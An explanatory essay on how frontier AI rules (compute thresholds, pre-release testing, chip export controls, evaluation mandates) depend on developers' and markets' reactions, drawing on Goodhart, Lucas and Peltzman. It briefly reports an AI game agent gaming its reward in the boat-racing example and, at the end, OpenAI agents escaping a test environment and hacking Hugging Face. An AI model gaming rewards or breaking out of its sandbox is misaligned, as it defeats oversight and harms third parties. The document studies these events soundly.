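# What AI governance rules assume about how developers and markets will respond

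## The four instruments and the reactions they count on

AI governance consists of the laws, regulations and voluntary commitments that governments and companies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants or chatbots that collect personal data. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). A smaller set of rules deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and with the specialised chips that companies use to train them.

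Four instruments account for most of that smaller set. A compute threshold is the amount of computing used in training above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Licensing requires a developer to get government approval before developing or releasing a model, whether a statute imposes the requirement or officials do so in practice. An export control limits the sale or sharing of chips, models or computing services abroad. An evaluation mandate requires a developer to test a model, or let others test it, and to act on or publish the results.

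These rules affect the danger only indirectly. A rule changes what a company must or may do, and the danger then shrinks or grows depending on how the company and the people who deal with it react. Lawmakers don't control that reaction. A response assumption is a premise, often unstated, about what developers, buyers or governments will do once the rule applies.

### How developers train models and pass them on

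Companies train a large model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until it predicts a very large body of text and other data well. Later, they fine-tune the model by adjusting the weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and they use reinforcement learning to adjust the weights according to scores given to the model's answers.

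All this takes arithmetic, mostly on numbers in floating-point form, the format in which computers store numbers of very different sizes. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. An engineer can work it out from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

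The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip of 2023, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 35% of that speed, 10,000 such chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about 33 days. Reaching 10^26 takes ten times as many chips or ten times as long. Developers can also estimate the total from the model's design. Pre-training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or small piece of text, in the training data, so a model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of data takes about 10^25 FLOP. Developers choose the number of weights and the amount of data, so they know the approximate size of a pre-training run before they start it.

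FLOP in this sense is a total count of operations, and thresholds for models use this total. Controls on chips instead use measures of speed, which is a rate in operations per second.

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. The new model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities, but the computing used to train the stronger model need not count toward the new model's total. New York's act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, while California's has no explicit provision for them, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

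If a developer publishes a trained model's weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download it, run it and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can still change, restrict or withdraw the model.

Training and running models both need chips, which many developers rent from cloud providers. Customers use the chips remotely, so a company in one country can train a model in a data centre in another without any chip crossing a border.

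### Compute thresholds

The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and regulators presume that a model belongs in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model does not belong in the class. The Commission can also add a model that is below the threshold. Developers of models in the class must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

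Two American states set their threshold ten times higher. Both the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. California's law also covers a person who "intends to use" that much computing, so duties can begin before the run ends. In both states, the heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. California's legislators explained in their findings that they wanted to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it.

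Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for a model's capacity to do harm, which nobody can measure before the model exists. The rule places duties on developers of large training runs so that the models with the greatest potential for harm receive the greatest care. This works only if developers keep choosing how much compute to use for the same reasons as before, and accept the duties whenever a run crosses the threshold. Even if every developer behaves as expected, compute can stop tracking capability.

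### Approval before release

Under a licence in the strict sense, a developer may not proceed without permission. The United States has an arrangement that on paper stops well short of this. It is based on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs federal agencies to set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The definition does not take computing power into account.

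Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. The order sets no waiting period before public release and disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Officials completed the detailed framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only because the Commerce Department used export controls in June against two models from Anthropic.

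The chain is easiest to see in the case of hacking. A developer brings officials a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and they measure how good it is. Trusted partners, including operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early and use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. By the time everyone else has it, including attackers, fewer weaknesses remain. For this to work, *developers must bring in their strongest models early and hold them back during the review*, although the order does not oblige them to do either. The benefit shrinks if a competitor, perhaps in a country outside the arrangement, releases an equally capable model during the wait.

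### Controls on chip exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence for exports that affect national security. Since October 2022, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security has used this power to restrict exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, mainly to limit what reaches China. The bureau sets performance levels for chips. A seller whose product exceeds them needs a licence to ship it to the listed countries, and the bureau can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. Some of the rules also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The US government has revised the performance levels and the licensing policy several times.

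Unlike the other instruments, export controls bind the seller, while the outcome depends on a foreign buyer who is not bound by American law. Sellers are expected to stop shipping, which leaves developers in the target country with less computing and slows the improvement of their models. This works only if *buyers who lose access to the chips cannot make up the lost computing at a bearable cost*, whether by smuggling, renting through the cloud, buying domestic chips or finding training methods that need less. Other countries that make chips or chip-making machines must also not fill the gap.

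Curl and Rozenshtein describe a supply chain that runs from chip makers to cloud providers, then model developers, and finally end users. As a rule of thumb, they say, measures become blunter the further upstream they act. A chip has many uses, so refusing to sell it also blocks the harmless ones.

### Duties to test

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing). The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives the details. Developers who sign it write a safety framework, test for risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and report to the EU's AI Office before release. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet the act's binding duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed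 the act's separate duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI in certain regulated products.

In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) interprets the AI laws of three US states, California, New York and Illinois, as a coordinated set in which each state added a layer. New York's law ended up closer to California's than its drafters first intended. Amendments of March 2026 replaced its test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue threshold, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains.

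| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | yes |
| Enforcement | attorney general | attorney general and Department of Financial Services | attorney general |

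California's law leaves much to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them and what it does about the results. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the statute defines by harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These duties do not specify the tests or a result that would stop a release. The developer must follow its framework but may rewrite it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Illinois adds an audit of whether the developer follows its own framework. The auditor may have no financial stake in the company, and its payment may not depend on the findings.

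An evaluation mandate works only if developers run tests that could turn out badly, and then change the model or its release when one does. Where the law requires publication, the mandate also depends on regulators, customers and journalists reading the results and treating careless developers differently from careful ones. Fines alone are unlikely to motivate developers. In New York and Illinois, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is under 0.2% of yearly revenue for any developer large enough to face the heavier duties.

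### Compliance, counterfactuals and market response

Compliance, or doing what a rule requires, is the easiest reaction to observe, but by itself it is weak evidence that the rule achieved anything. The rule's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual).

The Californian statute illustrates the gap between compliance and effect. According to its findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though some of the reporting was patchy. If the law covered five developers and four had already published frameworks, full compliance would produce one new framework plus any improvements to the other four.

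Market response covers what a regulated firm, and anyone who competes or trades with it, does beyond complying with a rule, such as changing prices or launch dates, switching suppliers or leaving a market. Dunne forecasts that many frontier developers will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's data protection law, because running separate systems for separate markets is inconvenient. If so, three states are in effect writing rules for the whole country. Firms could also launch later in the strict states, or customers could move to suppliers that the law does not cover.

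Every law has response assumptions, and many are sound, so having one is not a flaw in a rule. A company with $500 million in revenue will very likely publish a document that it has mostly written already. Dunne's forecast has a precedent. California's legislators even put one of their assumptions into the statute, finding that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models".

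Checking any of these premises means stating in advance who is expected to do what, deciding which observation would show that they did not, and then looking for it. This is fairly easy for a law about published frameworks, because anyone can compare the documents from before and after. It is much harder for chip controls, because the analyst has to estimate how much computing power Chinese developers would have bought without the US controls, and customs records don't contain that number.

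## How a predicted response can fail

Better data might narrow the gap in the chip case, but some critics of AI regulation think the more basic problem is that people react to rules in ways lawmakers do not allow for. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) makes this criticism of risk-based rules such as the EU's AI Act, which sort AI systems into classes by how much harm they might do and put heavier duties on the higher classes. According to Paz, such rules assume that effects are proportional to their causes, that a system's boundaries stay fixed, and that firms respond in largely predictable ways.

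### The argument from complexity

Paz draws on the study of complex adaptive systems, whose many parts keep adjusting to one another, as traders do in a market. In such a system, a small change can have a huge effect, a large change can have almost none, and some changes are hard to undo. Because firms treat a new rule as one more condition to adapt to, he expects harm to move elsewhere more often than it disappears.

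In his main example, a regulator tries to prevent discrimination in hiring and lending by classing AI systems that make such decisions as high-risk and requiring bias audits, documentation and human oversight. Firms respond by splitting each system into parts: one filters applicants, another makes recommendations, and a person signs off. Each part falls below the legal threshold. Auditors check the parts separately and find nothing wrong, and the rule looks successful on paper. But the combined system still discriminates, the person signing off mostly follows the filter, and smaller firms that cannot afford the arrangement leave the market.

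Paz invented this scenario and gives no data for it, though he writes that it reflects a pattern "repeatedly observed". His companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), uses data on engineering students who drop out of university. He applies the lesson to AI by analogy, and concedes that AI rules are too new and the data on them too fragmented for a comparable study.

The scenario is also in tension with the idea that reactions are hard to predict. Paz worked out what the firms would do from their incentives alone, and a drafter can do the same. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 exempts some systems from the high-risk class if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, and the imaginary firms use roughly this exemption. But the drafters denied it to any system that profiles individuals, as software that scores job applicants normally does. The scenario does support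 a more modest complaint, that a regulator who never asks how firms will react can mistake paperwork for safety.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) starts from the same theory but claims less. It focuses mostly on uncertainty about the technology and how its effects spread. Developers cannot reliably foresee which abilities a larger model will have, and a flaw in one widely used model can reach every product that depends on it. The paper also describes loops in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. For example, software that estimates house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then feed into the next estimates.

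Kolt and colleagues argue that this uncertainty can be a reason to act sooner. If harm spreads the way an epidemic does, each week of delay multiplies the damage, while the burden of an early precaution grows only linearly. Border closures, for example, work best at the start of a pandemic, when governments know least.

Firms' reactions can still be predictable. A regulator can be very unsure what next year's models will do and still be fairly sure that developers will publish a safety document if the law requires one. Calling a response "linear" also blurs the difference between a stable response and a proportionate one. A response is stable if the same rule draws the same reaction from firm to firm and from year to year, but it can be stable without being proportionate. For example, firms often cluster just under a legal size limit, which economists call bunching. A tiny difference in size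 then goes with a large difference in behaviour, as economists who study taxes expect.

### Relations that hold until a government relies on them

Economists had this argument half a century ago. Governments at the time compared policies with statistical models of the whole economy, which had roughly this form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy in a given period, x is government policy and other outside influences, and ε is random shocks. θ is a set of fixed numbers that summarise how people behave, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Analysts estimated θ from past data, then used it to calculate the effect of a policy that no government had yet tried.

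Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model's parameters, θ, can change when policy changes, an objection now known as the Lucas critique. Households and firms base their decisions partly on what they expect, and a new policy changes their expectations. If λ describes the policy, the model needs θ(λ) in place of θ. A model with a fixed θ can therefore forecast the next few months well and still be useless for choosing between policies.

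His best-known example is inflation. Sellers who see their own prices rise can't tell at once whether their goods have become more popular or all prices are going up. They produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. In a simplified version with made-up numbers:

output above trend (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While people expect 2% inflation, years with 4% inflation have output 1% above trend. An analyst studying those years finds that each extra point of inflation reliably brings half a point of output. If a government relies on this finding and holds inflation at 4% permanently, sellers come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and output returns to trend. The half-point effect may also change. Lucas derived it partly from how erratic the general price level is, so a more erratic policy would make it smaller.

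People's response to a policy also depends on how long they expect it to last. Households cut their spending less for a tax surcharge they know is temporary than for a permanent one, even though they pay the same amount that year. Similarly, chip buyers who expect a limit to tighten next year have a reason to stock up now, while those who expect it to lapse have a reason to wait. Compute thresholds also rely on a past relationship, the one between training compute and capability. The evidence for it comes from models that developers trained when larger runs brought no extra legal duties.

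The British economist Charles Goodhart met the same difficulty in practice. In 1970 he and colleagues at the Bank of England found a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank argued from this finding that it could end its direct limits on lending and control the money supply through interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relation had broken down for the broad measure of money. Banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could apparently profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money in a bank. In a half-joking footnote in 1975, Goodhart wrote what is now called Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control.

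Goodhart had noticed that in most rich countries the relation broke down worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen to watch. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports a later comparison of countries that supports this, since the targeted measure behaved differently from the others in each one. The British episode is not a clean test, because the Bank of England lifted its lending limits at the same time as it began to rely on the relation, and Goodhart blamed much of the breakdown on the competition that followed.

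Campbell's law, proposed in the 1970s by Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, holds that the more weight officials give to a number, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to questions on the final test. This wasted teaching time, and the scores stopped measuring what the pupils knew.

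Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He thought some statistics, such as the US census, resisted corruption fairly well, and noted that an outside evaluator had caught the Texarkana contractors. Unlike the inflation example, in which no one cheats, Campbell's cases involve people with a personal stake in the number. A developer who can release a model only if it passes a safety test has such a stake, and could train the model on questions like those in the test.

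### Safer cars and faster drivers

The older argument closest to AI safety rules concerns cars. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, windshields that resist penetration, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them.

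In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared such predictions with the record of actual deaths and concluded that riskier driving had offset virtually the whole gain. He reasoned from what he called a demand for risk. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash gives up less safety by driving fast, and so drives faster. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians from faster cars, and Peltzman's data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

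Sources differ in how strongly they state the claim. *Regulation* (2023), from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, opens with Peltzman's boldest line, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman's 1975 monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found the evidence only "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Later researchers mostly disagreed with the strong claim that drivers offset all of the safety gain from regulation. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, objected that the original figures grouped too much together. After he allowed for motorcycles and removed some doubtful measures, the same model showed that regulation had reduced deaths, and he found no effect on pedestrians. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting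 behaviour*, found that drivers did offset some of the gain, but the engineering benefit was much larger. *Buckle up or slow down?* produced imprecise estimates. According to the blog post *Peltzman Effect*, research by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav on compulsory seat-belt laws found little or no sign of the effect. Together, this evidence suggests that drivers may offset part of the gain, but probably not all of it.

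### Rules that name a stand-in

Carmakers installed the seat belts, so cars still had what the law required. Other rules fail because they name a proxy, or stand-in, for what lawmakers care about, and the two stop matching. *The governance misspecification problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on such a proxy.

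In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by racing. Instead, the program learned to circle through the same bonus items, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire, and never finished the course.

Lawmakers often knowingly choose a proxy because it is easier to apply than the standard it stands in for, which is reasonable as long as the mismatch between the two is tolerable. For example, some people drive safely above 55 miles an hour and others dangerously below it, but drivers and police can apply a limit of 55 far more easily than an order to drive safely.

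The mismatch can grow even when nobody is trying to avoid the rule, a problem called proxy drift. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers, including foreign ones, kept getting faster, so officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 85,000 million by the end of 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then engineers could link ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

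Avoidance means changing what the rule measures without changing what lawmakers care about. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a system that sent missiles onto an orbital path and brought them down before they completed one circuit, so legally they were never in orbit. After the American chip controls of October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. These were still very useful for training AI, and a year later the Commerce Department restricted them as well.

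Displacement occurs when the regulated activity moves to a place, firm or method that the rule does not cover. A developer might train its next model in a country without a compute threshold, or users might leave a restricted closed model for an open-weight one. A counter-policy is a measure that another government adopts in response to the rule. If its companies lose access to foreign chips, that government may subsidise domestic ones or stop exporting metals that chipmakers need. It can keep up a counter-policy at a loss for years, whereas a firm moves only if moving is profitable.

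Each of these failures calls for a different repair.

| Failure | Who acts | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy drift | engineers and buyers, for reasons unrelated to the rule | update the measure regularly |
| Avoidance | the regulated firm | define the measure more broadly, or close gaps quickly |
| Displacement | firms or customers who move out of reach | agree common rules with other jurisdictions, or lighten the duty |
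| Counter-policy | another government | negotiate, or count the likely retaliation as a cost beforehand |

Any of the four failures can lead to a reversed effect, in which the outcome the rule was meant to improve ends up worse than it would have been without the rule. Most failures are milder, and the rule achieves less than intended. But theorists have built a game-theory model in which a weak safety standard lowers safety, and critics say several past technology rules backfired in similar ways.

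Drift and avoidance can be hard to tell apart, as a dispute over an early MP3 player showed. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties. Congress had digital tape recorders in mind and left copies on computer hard drives out of the act's definitions. The record industry later sued the maker of the Rio, an MP3 player. The court found that the act did not apply because the Rio took music only from hard drives, and acknowledged that any maker could escape the act by passing music through a computer.

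If customers already kept their music on computers and the company built a player to suit them, the act had drifted. If the company chose that design to escape the royalty, it was avoiding the act. The device could be the same in both cases, so the distinction depends on what the company would have built if the act had covered hard drives. The Rio was probably a case of drift, since MP3 files were on computers anyway, but a manufacturer that redesigned its recorder after reading the judgment would have been avoiding the act. The same problem arises with distillation in AI. A developer may choose it because it costs less or because it keeps training compute below a threshold, and the finished model looks the same either way.

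### Adding up the rule and the reaction

The effect of a rule has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of behaviour on the outcome × change in behaviour caused by the rule)

The direct effect is what the rule would do if everyone otherwise carried on as before. The term in brackets is the reaction. In the car dispute, the engineering estimate is that for every 100 deaths with the safety features, there would have been 120 without them, so the direct effect is −20. On the bold reading of Peltzman, faster driving adds about 20 deaths, making the total roughly zero. For Crandall and Graham, it adds well under 20. Both sides accept the direct effect and the possibility of a reaction, but they disagree about the size of the reaction.

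Displacement works the same way. Suppose that an activity causes 100 units of harm a year, and a rule cuts the harm by 30% wherever it applies. Some of the activity leaves the rule's reach, perhaps for operators who take fewer precautions. There it causes 150 units of harm for every 100 it caused before. If a share s leaves, the total is

70 × (1 − s) + 150 × s = 70 + 80s

If nobody leaves, harm falls to 70. If a quarter leaves, it falls to 90, so the rule achieves a third of the expected reduction. At s = 37.5% harm is back at 100, and above that the rule increases harm, which reaches 110 at s = 50%. In the formula, the direct effect is −30, the effect of behaviour on the outcome is +80 if everyone leaves, and s is the change in behaviour.

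For other numbers, let c be the fraction by which the rule cuts harm where it applies, and h the harm outside its reach relative to the harm before. The break-even share is

s* = c ÷ (c + h − 1)

With c = 0.3 and h = 1.5, this gives 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%. If h is 1, meaning the activity is as harmful outside as it was before, the rule breaks even only when everybody leaves. Displacement alone can therefore cancel a rule's benefit but can't make the rule increase total harm. That happens only if the activity also becomes more dangerous when it moves, for instance because the new operators are less careful or because nobody can monitor them any longer.

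A stricter rule has a higher break-even point. If it cuts harm by 60% where it applies, the break-even point rises to about 55%. But a stricter rule also gives more firms a reason to leave, so the share that leaves tends to rise too.

The share s also has to measure harm, because counting firms can mislead badly. Suppose a quarter of the activity leaves, but it is the riskiest quarter and caused half of the original harm. Harm from the activity that stays falls from 50 to 35, harm from the activity that leaves rises from 50 to 75, and total harm rises from 100 to 110. An official who saw three-quarters of the activity still under the rule might easily call the rule a success.

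### How much a regulator has to predict

The main objection to the general claim is that people can adapt to a rule and still be predictable. Lucas himself argued that analysts cannot forecast how people will react when governments change policy through a string of unannounced decisions, but have some hope of estimating the reaction when governments follow a rule that people know and understand. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

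Other economists turned this into a method. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, simulated different rates of money growth in two existing models while letting people's expectations adjust to each policy. This made it possible to calculate how people would adapt, although the accuracy of the forecasts depended on the models. By the same reasoning, the unpublished American framework for testing frontier models makes developers' reactions harder to forecast than a public rule would.

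Simple incentives are sometimes enough to predict a response. When a rule sets a sharp performance limit in a profitable market, regulators can expect sellers to design products just inside it. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, plainly expected this. *The governance misspecification problem* reports her saying that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that it could still do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Paz recommends that regulators test rules in computer simulations, which he values more for exposing possible side effects than for prediction. His proposal still relies on forecasts of how firms will respond, because whoever programs the simulated firms has to decide how they react.

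A regulator may also need much less than a precise forecast. In the displacement example, an official who can say only that between 10% and 30% of the harm will move outside the rule's reach still knows that the total will be between 78 and 94, and the rule helps throughout that range. Supercomputer officials in 1991 did not need to foresee clusters to know that a limit in operations per second would become outdated. Computers had been getting faster for decades, which was reason enough to plan for updates.

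Knowing the direction of a reaction is not enough when the reaction works against the rule and might outweigh it. If the official's range is 20% to 50%, the total could be anything from 86 to 110, so even the sign of the effect is uncertain. Crandall and Graham therefore called the amount of offsetting behaviour the key question for policymakers.

That amount is hard to measure for frontier AI because only a handful of companies train the largest models, and a single decision by one of them can change the total. By contrast, tens of millions of Americans drove cars in the 1960s, so one driver's quirks hardly affected the average. Regulators can at least ask each AI company what it intends to do. But a company that opposes a bill has a reason to exaggerate how readily it would leave, so what it did after the last such law passed is better evidence than its testimony.

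## Compute thresholds

A law that puts duties on developers above a compute threshold depends on four premises:

1. Training compute tracks what a model can do.
2. Developers will keep gaining capability through the kinds of computing that the law counts.
3. They will measure this computing in the same way and report it honestly.
4. Few of them will shrink a training run to stay under the threshold.

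The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on all four assumptions, as does the 10^26 threshold in California and Illinois. Proxy drift occurs when compute stops tracking capability, or when capability starts to come from computing that nobody counts. Avoidance occurs when a developer shrinks a run to escape the duties. The evidence of drift is now strong, while the case that avoidance happens still rests mostly on arithmetic.

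### Compute as a stand-in for capability

When developers keep to one training recipe, more compute reliably produces a better model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces data on 231 language models in which larger training runs went with better prediction of the next piece of text. Compute is less closely linked to results on practical tests. It partly predicts a model's average score over many tasks, but it poorly predicts the score on any single task. This is a difficulty for safety law because legislators worry more about particular abilities, such as help with biological weapons, than about averages.

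*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, puts the link into a formula, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is useful here because the formula separates scale from skill:

C = k log F + b

A model's estimated capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, and on two numbers, k and b. The number k measures how much additional compute helps when the training recipe stays the same, and b measures how good the recipe is. The researchers estimated k by comparing models within one family, then calculated b for each model. Better data and training methods raise b, so developers need less compute to reach the same capability.

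A threshold fixes training compute, F, so the capability it marks, k log F + b, rises whenever b does. Models just under the threshold therefore improve every year without their developers taking on any new duties. *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A capability that needed 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act, would need about 10^24 by mid-2026 on the slowest estimate and about 3 × 10^21 on the fastest.

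Developers have mostly used these efficiency gains to train bigger models. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that scale was still growing faster than efficiency, though they thought the measurements very uncertain. The growth rate in compute lies inside the range from 3 to 60, so the data do not show whether regulators should raise the threshold to follow the largest training runs or lower it as a given capability takes less compute to reach.

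Some researchers conclude that legislators should not write a numerical threshold into law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". Regulators could account for efficiency gains by lowering the threshold on a schedule, but changes in how developers build models are harder to correct for.

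### Gains from computing that the law does not count

In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Counting operations was a fair way to rank models at the time. Developers have since turned to other methods, which the article describes.

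The most important of these techniques is reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 50% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. OpenAI's o1, which had reasoning training and used more compute on each answer, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published that figure or confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o. The evidence is firmer for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

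Laws that add up all training operations include reasoning training, but they count each operation equally, even though an operation used for reasoning training added far more capability than one used for further pre-training. This problem could partly correct itself. Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would soon make up most of the total and be large enough to push models over the threshold.

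Other sources of capability don't count toward the compute total, however large they grow. One is distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance using 3% of the larger model's training compute. The usual totals also leave out reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning and take a lot of compute to build and run. Tools can add capability without any extra training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a language model a much stronger programmer by connecting it to a coding environment.

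A model can also perform better by using more computation after training, for example by producing many answers to a question and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustrative example in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if it can sample and reason repeatedly. A count of training operations does not reflect this difference because the extra computation happens when someone uses the model.

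Erben and colleagues wrote that compute thresholds would no longer work as a preventive tool if developers stopped pre-training larger models and instead kept improving old ones with later training that uses little compute. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover such models would give regulators too much paperwork to handle. In 2025, the researchers found no sign that developers were making this shift.

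### Claude models under 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Some had used much less. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithms research, even if training runs do not grow much. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 summarises his post in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

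According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the total covers both pre-training and later training. That rules out the explanation that Anthropic left out reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, noted that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26. If he is right, a compute threshold may still identify the largest models but miss capable ones just below them.

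This is proxy drift, and nothing in it suggests avoidance. A company that had kept its training runs small to escape the law would have little reason to announce it, and even less to ask for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models, as Anthropic has done since June 2026. A cheaper way to train a good model is useful whatever the law says. Anthropic does have an interest in looking efficient, since Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it had filed with the US securities regulator by late October. But McCandlish also accepted that the figures would help competitors, and a company has no obvious reason to invent a disclosure that invites more regulation of itself.

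Law firms had expected the opposite. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that cheaper computing and rising investment would push more and more developers over California's compute threshold. That may still happen to others, but Anthropic's training methods improved fast enough to keep strong models below it.

Keeping a model under the compute threshold has a limited effect in California. The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", as quoted in California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act*. One training run above 10^26 operations is therefore enough to cover a company, which must then publish a safety framework if its revenue is high enough. Its models below the threshold are exempt only from the duties that apply to each frontier model,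 such as publishing a summary of the model's catastrophic risks. A company that kept every model below the threshold would avoid both kinds of duty.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The incident may have exposed this gap, though accounts of why California's law did not cover it do not quite match. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports only that the state said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The law has a separate test for which incidents a developer must report, so the hack might have gone unreported even with a lower compute threshold.

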